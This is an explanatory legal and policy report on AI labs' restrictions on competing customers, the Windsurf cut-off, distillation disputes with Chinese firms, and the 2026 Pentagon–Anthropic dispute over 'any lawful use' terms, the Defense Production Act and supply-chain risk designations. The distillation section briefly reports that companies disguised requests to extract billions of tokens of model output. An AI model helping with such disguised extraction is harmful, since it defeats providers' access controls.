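The big labs all limit competition in their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from using a model's output to develop AI models "that compete with our products and services", with some exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services".

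OpenAI and Google restrict the development of competing models, while Anthropic's term also covers other products. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that, read literally, the term applies to a coding or legal app built on Claude if Anthropic sells something similar. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and tools for legal and financial work a year later. A customer that complies when it signs up can therefore break the term later without changing anything, if Anthropic enters its market. Anthropic clearly doesn't enforce the term that strictly, since it has kept selling to Cursor, whose coding tool competes directly with Claude Code.

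A court probably wouldn't enforce these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that bans on competing are the least likely of a lab's terms to survive a legal challenge. They accept that most users have entered into a contract, but argue that the lab probably doesn't own what it is trying to protect.

When a customer breaks a software license, the seller can usually sue for copyright infringement. But copyright requires a human author, so a lab probably has no copyright in its model's answers, and Anthropic assigns any rights it has in them to the customer. Henderson and Lemley think a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets automatically, are probably not protected either. The lab would have to sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law claims that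 amount to copyright under another name.

A dispute over song lyrics shows how this could defeat a lab's claim. Fans transcribe lyrics on the website Genius, whose terms forbid copying. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions and sued for breach of contract, because it did not own the copyright in the songs. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022 because Genius was asking for control over copying, which is what copyright provides. Henderson and Lemley think a lab that sued a competitor for training a model on its answers would be in nearly the same position. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, likewise rejected an attempt by the social media company X to use its terms against a firm that had collected public posts.

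Other courts disagree. The federal appeals court in Chicago held in 1996 that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it, and many courts have followed that decision. Alsup said he was not ruling on "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which fits a negotiated deal between a lab and a large software company. The wording of the term may matter too. OpenAI's ban covers how the output is used, which is close to what copyright covers, while Anthropic's covers what the customer uses the service for. The preemption argument therefore seems stronger for a company that trained a model on Claude's answers than for one that had Claude Code write a competing program.

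The terms can also be challenged under competition law, because courts are more suspicious of a seller that deals only with buyers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal at all. In 2024 a California court allowed a suit alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that signed noncompetition agreements. Even a valid term binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online, a competitor that never accepted the terms can train on those answers without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

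None of this gives anyone a right to use Claude. A lab can close an account on its own, but it needs a court to award it damages. Henderson and Lemley found that as of 2024 labs had suspended accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction to enforce these terms. They suspect labs are reluctant to sue because a company that trained its models on other people's websites would have to argue that website terms are enforceable.

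If a court struck down the no-competition term, Anthropic could not collect damages from a customer for breaching it and might lose the right to suspend a customer immediately for competing. But it could still end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The best precedent for a cut-off company is the case in which courts ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, a data analytics firm. However, hiQ was collecting profiles that LinkedIn showed to the public, whereas a lab's customer wants the lab to keep running a model for it.

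### Would Windsurf have had an antitrust case?

If Windsurf had sued Anthropic for illegal monopolization over the cut-off in a California federal court in June 2025, it would have had to meet the Ninth Circuit's three conditions and prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. The rule that ordinary customers cannot bring this kind of claim would not have barred the suit, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code.

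The strongest part of the case is that Anthropic had sold to Windsurf voluntarily and then chose to stop. Windsurf said that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". A court could presume that the sales were profitable, as the Supreme Court did with the joint ski ticket in *Aspen*, although Anthropic might show that it earned more by using its scarce computing capacity for someone else. The argument works only for the Claude 3.x models, because Anthropic had never supplied Claude 4 directly to Windsurf and so did not end an existing arrangement by withholding it.

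Windsurf also had good evidence that Anthropic was selling the same product to similar customers, since the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot all bought Claude. Anthropic could fairly answer that OpenAI was not about to buy any of them, but Microsoft was already a major investor in OpenAI, so Anthropic was evidently not refusing everyone with ties to its rival. However, the same evidence weakens Windsurf's account of Anthropic's motive, because a company trying to take over the market for coding tools would be unlikely to cut off Windsurf and keep supplying Cursor.

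**The profit sacrifice** is much harder to prove under the "only conceivable purpose" test. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI helps Windsurf, since he openly said that Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. But he also gave an ordinary business reason, the shortage of computing capacity. If other customers were waiting to buy that capacity, Anthropic gave up little or nothing by taking it from Windsurf. Windsurf could reply that Anthropic kept serving Windsurf users who brought their own accounts, which also used capacity. But those users paid Anthropic, which again suggests that it sacrificed little profit.

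The claim fails most clearly on market power. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion business market for AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Brookings. The Ninth Circuit said in a 1997 case that courts generally look for a share of about 65% before they infer market power from share alone. Anthropic's position was weaker still in coding tools, where Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor had roughly equal shares that added up to a little over 70%.

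Windsurf could argue for a narrower market limited to models good enough for professional coding, where Claude was widely considered the leader, but Windsurf itself called Gemini 2.5 Pro "a strong alternative" in its announcement. Brookings adds that cut-off developers can also turn to OpenAI's models or to cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights. Developers could run out of good alternatives if all the big American labs refused to supply competing apps and the Chinese models fell behind. Even then, each lab might have too small a market share to count as a monopolist.

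In Europe, the Android Auto judgment would have somewhat improved Windsurf's chances, but Windsurf would have struggled to prove that Anthropic was dominant. The European courts once upheld a finding that British Airways, with just under 40% of the market, was dominant in its dealings with travel agents, but its competitors there were far smaller than OpenAI and Google.

The other two refusals would be even harder to challenge. OpenAI sells models as capable as Anthropic's and could hardly claim that it needed Claude to compete. Most companies covered by the ownership rule are ordinary customers rather than competitors. Those that make their own models, such as Alibaba, would have to show that Anthropic's security reasons were not a valid business justification.

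Anthropic would face more legal risk if it had cut off coding tools because they also offered OpenAI's models. That would resemble the newspaper's refusals in *Lorain Journal*. A joint refusal would also be riskier, because *Colgate* protects only a seller that decides alone. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to supply a company, that company would not need to prove that any of them was a monopolist.

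An antitrust suit from September 2026 also depends on whether labs acted together, though it does not concern a refusal to supply. Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down AI development and so made the subscriptions less valuable. The evidence is largely public, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement rather than just similar opinions.

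Brookings concludes that current antitrust law offers cut-off developers little hope, and it favors a new rule against unreasonable discrimination among similar customers.

### What the contract gives a cut-off customer

A customer that cannot use antitrust law may still have a contract claim, but it would be of little use under Anthropic's current standard terms. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It can suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the usage policy or building a competing product, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and to restore service once the problem is fixed, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

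An app developer that loses access to a model can lose its own customers and may have to pay more for a replacement. The terms exclude damages for lost profits, lost business and the cost of substitutes, and cap any other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

The dispute procedure is another obstacle, because customers must try to settle informally for 45 days before they can begin arbitration. A customer with 30 days' notice could therefore lose access before an arbitrator has the case. The terms let the customer seek an injunction in the meantime, but a judge who granted one would probably protect only the notice period, since the customer has no right to service after that.

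California law governs these contracts outside Europe. In April 2025, the state's highest court held that a contract can limit damages for breach of contract alone, but not for willful injury. A customer that wanted more than the cap would therefore have to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud. That might be possible if, for example, Anthropic had promised a developer long-term access in order to learn the developer's plans, while always intending to cut it off.

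If terms like these had covered Windsurf, less than a week's notice would not have been enough to end the contract. But Anthropic could have replied that it had reduced Windsurf's capacity without ending the contract, and the standard terms do not promise a specific amount. Large customers often negotiate their own agreements, and guaranteed capacity or a longer notice period would have helped Windsurf far more than an antitrust claim. Windsurf's public statement criticized Anthropic's conduct but did not accuse it of breaking a contract.

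Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company have a second source of supply, as Windsurf did, but the ban on competing still applies to them. Anthropic (2024) already included the same ban in its terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud.

### Distillation

Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for the ownership rule. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many varied prompts, records the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often harmless. Labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and in 2023 Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to build a small chatbot called Alpaca. But it also lets a competitor copy some of the results of expensive research for the price of the queries.

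American complaints about Chinese distillation grew after the ownership rule took effect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in early 2026, and that the White House did the same in April. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said that the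 Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its Commerce Ministry had already responded to a claim that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also said the practice was widespread in both countries.

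Preventing distillation is a strong legal justification for refusing a customer. The concern about investment raised in *Trinko* applies directly, because a lab that supplies a distiller shares the results of its research with a rival for the price of an ordinary subscription. The justification is weaker for refusing a Chinese-owned retailer that wants a customer service chatbot and has no plans to train a model. To refuse buyers like that, Anthropic has to rely on its broader security concerns, or simply on its freedom to choose its customers.

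Refusing to sell is also an imperfect defense. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China even before the ownership rule, and the agencies say that Chinese companies extracted Claude's answers anyway. The agencies' advisory describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic has to find out who is behind an account before it can use the ownership rule to close it.

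## The Pentagon's demand and the threat to compel a sale (January to February 2026)

The companies that Anthropic turned away in 2025 could complain, or sue with little chance of winning. The Pentagon had more power. It already used Claude and wanted to keep using it on different terms. When Anthropic refused those terms, Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force the company to supply the model.

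### Two limits in the contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got agreements of the same size. Officials evidently didn't think the two limits in Anthropic's usage policy, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, made the company a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret facility clearance while both limits were in place.

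The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform Pentagon staff use to access AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

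Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on January 9, 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract the Pentagon uses to buy AI services within 180 days (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

An "any lawful use" term takes away the supplier's say over which lawful uses to allow, though the Pentagon must still obey the law. Suppose a military agency buys phone location records from a data broker and wants to use Claude to work out where millions of Americans live, work and worship. If the purchase and the analysis are legal, the term would permit the analysis, but Anthropic's policy would not.

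Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from early December. The argument became public in January, when Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

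### Unreliable weapons, outdated laws and a vendor's veto

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about gaps in the law. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. If this is legal, Amodei argues, it is only because the law has not caught up. In that case, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

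Anthropic objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because, Amodei said, current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

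The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on February 26 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which uses to allow. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) gives a fair version of this argument, which is that the military answers for its conduct to Congress, the courts and its chain of command, and that private companies don't normally decide what it may lawfully do. The paper also takes seriously the worry that rivals such as China accept no such limits.

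The objection is also practical. "Mass" and "autonomous" are imprecise terms, and a commander may not have time to argue about what they cover. A ship under attack, for instance, may need software that identifies incoming missiles faster than any officer can approve each shot. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, he had good reason to object, because no navy would want to depend on a call to a software company during a battle.

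Calling the policy a "veto" overstates its power, because Anthropic could neither monitor compliance nor technically enforce it. The district court found no evidence that the company had asked for any role in operations beyond that policy. The Pentagon could have used Claude as it liked and argued about the contract afterwards. But the policy would still constrain a department that meant to keep its promises, even if nobody could check.

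Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Both positions are reasonable, but neither explains why the Pentagon and Anthropic had to do business with each other. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should have settled the matter by writing rules for military AI, which would at least have addressed Anthropic's point about outdated surveillance law.

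### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. Or he might invoke the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) made the threat public within hours.

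Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. An official can believe both that a technology is essential and that its owner is unreliable, but the Pentagon could not sensibly carry out both threats, because the designation would remove Claude from the same systems for which a DPA order would require it. Amodei added that if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with the move and keep its models available in the meantime.

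By then, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected two of OpenAI's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force.

The part of its contract that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also relied on technical controls and on its own staff working alongside the government's for protection. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI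 the terms for which it blacklisted Anthropic. But the deal does suggest that the Pentagon could accept the principles as long as the supplier did not set the limits.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The government had chosen to exclude Claude in the long run rather than compel its sale, but both men still demanded temporary service. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither named a law that required Anthropic to do so, but Amodei had already offered a smooth transition, so the demand was easy to meet.

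### How a rated order works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950. The original Act had seven titles, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials therefore cannot simply seize a copy of Claude under the Act.

Three titles remain. Title I, the only one under which Hegseth's threat makes sense, lets the president direct private companies' production and sales. Title III pays companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including a power to collect information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made labs report on their training runs and safety tests, but Trump rescinded the order.

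Title I gives the president two main powers. The priorities power lets him require a company to perform defense contracts before any others. He can also require anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it, "for the purpose of assuring such priority". The allocations power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

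The government normally uses the priorities power by placing a rated order under Commerce Department regulations (15 CFR part 700). A rated order is an ordinary purchase order that also includes a priority rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. The usual rating is DO, and a higher rating, DX, is for the most urgent programs.

Suppose an engine maker has promised its whole spring output to an airline and then receives a DO-rated order for twenty engines. It must fill the military order on time even if the airline has to wait. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so that the turbine blade maker gives those engines priority too. The government pays for what it orders, and the engine maker can't charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable civilian order.

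The Pentagon has estimated that it places around 300,000 rated orders a year. Most are routine, and suppliers rarely fight them.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. It has to turn down a delivery date it cannot meet, but must offer the earliest date it can. It may also reject an order if:

- the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
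- the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed";
- it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any in the past two years.

The last ground could matter to a lab that uses a model internally and has never released it. But a supplier cannot use any of these grounds to discriminate among customers, and all of them apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If Commerce directed a lab to accept an order anyway, the lab would have to argue that the statute itself did not allow the directive.

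Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but its executives would care about the prison term. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The Act protects companies that comply from liability to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a jury award to Eastern Air Lines over jets that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late during the Vietnam War, because military priorities could excuse the delay.

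Presidents have used the allocations power much less. The government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War but has hardly used the power since. Rozenshtein takes this history from James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court who has studied the Act.

The clearest case of a president making reluctant companies sell came in January 2001. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, was close to bankruptcy, and its natural gas suppliers wanted to stop deliveries because they feared it would not pay. President Clinton used the DPA, along with another statute, to make them continue, and President Bush extended the order for about two weeks. The order required the suppliers to sell the same gas they were already selling, a much simpler demand than the one Anthropic faced.

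### Serving the Pentagon first

How far the DPA would have reached depends on what the Pentagon ordered. The easiest order to defend would have kept Anthropic's usage policy and required the company to serve the Pentagon before other customers. If Anthropic had been short of computing capacity, for example, it might have had to process military analysts' requests before a bank's.

The priorities power is meant for demands like this one. The statute covers services as well as goods, and the government already uses the power to buy software. The order would not require a new product. It also would not change anything Claude says, so Anthropic would have no free speech claim. Anthropic's best defense would be that it could not deliver by the date in the order, but that would only delay the sale.

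The government could probably also make Anthropic accept a new contract after the old one ran out, because the statute lets the president require a company to accept a contract as well as to fill it quickly. So if the president insists, a lab that sells a model to the public probably can't refuse to sell it to the Pentagon on the lab's usual terms. But such an order would have given Hegseth nothing new, because he already had Claude with the usage policy attached.

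### The same model without the usage policy

Hegseth most likely wanted the same Claude without the two clauses. The government's best argument is that this is not a new product, because the Pentagon would run the same model on the same computers and get the same answers, and only the contract terms would differ. The allocations power also expressly lets the president set conditions.

Anthropic could argue that it does not sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the government would be asking for a service the company does not offer. This argument is weak for a model that runs on the Pentagon's own systems, because removing the clauses that set those limits would not change the model.

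Anthropic's better argument is that the two limits are regularly established terms of sale. The government could reply that Anthropic adapts its policy to the customer and had offered to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon. But its policy for the Pentagon had always included these two limits. The Commerce Department could override this ground for rejecting an order, but that would leave open whether the statute lets the president rewrite a seller's terms.

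The wording of the priorities power favors Anthropic. It lets the president compel a company to accept a contract in order to give that contract priority, and deleting a ban on surveillance does not move the Pentagon ahead of any other customer. The government therefore has more reason to rely on the allocations power, whose wording Rozenshtein thinks arguably favors the government. He also quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

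The regulations make the government's position harder to defend than the statute's broad wording suggests. Under Commerce Department policy, officials may use allocations only when priorities cannot secure enough supply for defense, or when using priorities would severely disrupt the civilian economy. The Pentagon already had enough access to Claude and wanted permission to use it in ways Anthropic did not allow. Commerce could change its policy, but doing so for one contract would look bad in court.

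A further limit on Title I probably would not apply to an order about one customer's contract. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, essential to defense and otherwise unobtainable without hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute's text requires them only for controls on general distribution, which do not include an order about a single contract.

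Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized a power of vast economic or political significance before the executive uses it. If the president can remove one supplier's conditions, he can presumably remove any supplier's, including a drug company's ban on using its products in executions, as long as he ties the order to national defense.

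The government would argue that the Defense Production Act grants economic power about as clearly as Congress ever does, and that removing two clauses from one contract is not a vast use of that power. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The government's argument became harder to defend in February 2026, when the Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs and showed that it would read a president's emergency powers narrowly.

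The free speech objection is much weaker. Losing a contract clause would not make Anthropic express anything, and Amodei could still criticize the Pentagon. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The Court said Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters, because hosting them was conduct, not speech. Supplying a tool to the military looks more like hosting a recruiter than publishing an opinion.

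This is a close case. The government could have relied on the broader statute and a court's usual caution about national defense, while Anthropic would have had the more natural reading of the priorities power and the Commerce Department's own rules on its side.

### Retraining Claude

If Claude had also learned in training to decline some tasks, such as choosing targets without human review, removing the clauses might not have been enough for the Pentagon. The Pentagon might then have ordered Anthropic to train a replacement.

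The "new product" objection is strongest here because the model the Pentagon wanted did not exist yet. Lee and colleagues argue that a model without its trained safeguards is a fundamentally different system, whose behavior is harder to predict when mistakes are most serious. They may exaggerate the difference, since Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, which refuses less than the commercial model but is still recognizably similar to it.

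That history also gives the government its best argument. Anthropic already trained special versions of Claude for national security customers, so retraining was arguably a service it performed. The Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. The president can also direct an order to anyone he finds "capable" of performing it, even if the company doesn't currently sell what the order calls for.

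The government could also cite General Motors, which had never made ventilators when Trump ordered his health secretary in March 2020 to use the DPA to require the company to accept contracts for them. The health department then placed a rated contract worth $489 million for 30,000 machines. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm and did not challenge the order. The episode shows how officials read the Act, though no court confirmed their reading.

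Baker found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security also believe the government can require companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. He disagrees, arguing that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly. The major questions doctrine strengthens his argument, because a president who could order a retrained model could use the same power to order companies to redesign cars or medicines.

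The nearest precedents come from the FBI's attempts to make Apple help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Another in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken a phone's security. Apple objected, partly on free speech grounds, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Both cases involved the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers. The DPA directly grants the power to compel, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

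An order to retrain Claude also raises a serious question of compelled speech. The First Amendment generally bars the government from making people express views they reject, and Anthropic could argue that its training choices are editorial. On this view, ordering the company to train out Claude's objections to mass surveillance is like ordering a publisher to rewrite a book. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media company can express itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends to algorithms, and the Court has never decided whether a language model's behavior is its maker's speech.

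The government would answer that it was ordering equipment. Nautical charts are full of words and symbols, but nobody thinks a mapmaker commissioned by a navy to make them is endorsing the voyage. Only Pentagon staff would read Claude's answers, and they would not mistake them for Anthropic's opinions.

The strength of a First Amendment defense would depend largely on what the order required. Making Claude argue that mass surveillance is good for democracy would be very close to compelled speech, while stopping it from refusing to sort location records looks more like changing what a machine does. The second kind of order is much more likely, so the limits of the statute would probably protect Anthropic better than the First Amendment would.

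Even a valid order might not get the Pentagon what it wanted. The priorities power does not cover employment contracts, so the president could not stop the company's engineers from resigning. A judge would also have trouble telling whether a disappointing model resulted from defiance or a hard technical problem.

### The Act since February

The Pentagon never issued the order. Bullock had expected Anthropic to comply with such an order under protest, because defying it carried criminal penalties, and to ask a judge to block it within days. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win such a case if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior, but it did not. Talks continued after the designation, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic went to court over its exclusion.

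No DPA order against any AI lab has become public since. The administration has used the Act for at least two other purposes, neither of which involved an order to an unwilling seller. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that Trump invoked it in June to let weapons makers work out voluntary agreements on munitions supply. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration turned to DPA funding in October to raise fuel production.

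The Act was still in force in early December 2026. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, but an extension printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the extension into law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Unless Congress acts again by December 11, the power to issue Title I orders will lapse, as it did for several weeks in the fall of 2025.

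A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 and confine the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could restrict the president, who can now act whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense. The restriction might not have helped Anthropic much, because the president himself declares national emergencies.

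The government can also take the milder step of buying only from suppliers that accept its terms. Hegseth's January memorandum did this for the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar clause for AI suppliers. It would license agencies to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and bar the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The clause would therefore cover refusals trained into a model as well as restrictions in a usage policy. An agency needs no emergency power to ask for these terms, and a lab can decline them, as the steel companies in *Perkins* could. But a lab that declines loses more business if every agency asks for the same terms.

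## Punishing a refusal: the supply-chain risk designation in two courts (from March 2026)

Anthropic would have had little basis for a lawsuit if the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude in February, because *Perkins* leaves the government free to choose its suppliers. But Trump and Hegseth went much further, taking four measures against the company over five days. Anthropic challenged all four. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled three of them unlawful, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the fourth.

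### Four measures in five days

Trump's ban of February 27 applied to every federal agency, including those with no role in defense. It was permanent and took effect immediately, apart from the six-month phase-out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury followed on Monday, March 2.

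In a post that afternoon, Hegseth announced that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer airlines' billing questions. It would also have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the computers that Claude runs on.

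The same post directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates back to 2010 and covers only the Pentagon's purchases. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, from September 2025.

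Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases and from contractors' work on those purchases, but they don't let the Pentagon decide what a contractor uses in its unrelated business. Within days of the designations, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future defense contracts.

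The damage spread beyond defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026.

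### Two statutes, two courts

Before excluding a supplier under either statute, an official must conclude in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder step would reasonably reduce the risk. The two statutes' definitions of supply-chain risk differ by only a few words, but much of the litigation depended on them.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
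| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product or its data |
| What the law protects | national security systems | covered information technology products |
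| Notice to the supplier before exclusion | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | a federal trial court | the D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under § 4713. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally cannot take other federal claims that no trial court has heard. On March 9 Anthropic therefore filed a petition in Washington against the § 4713 designation and a lawsuit in San Francisco against everything else.

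The courts soon ruled differently. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, the contractor boycott and the § 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

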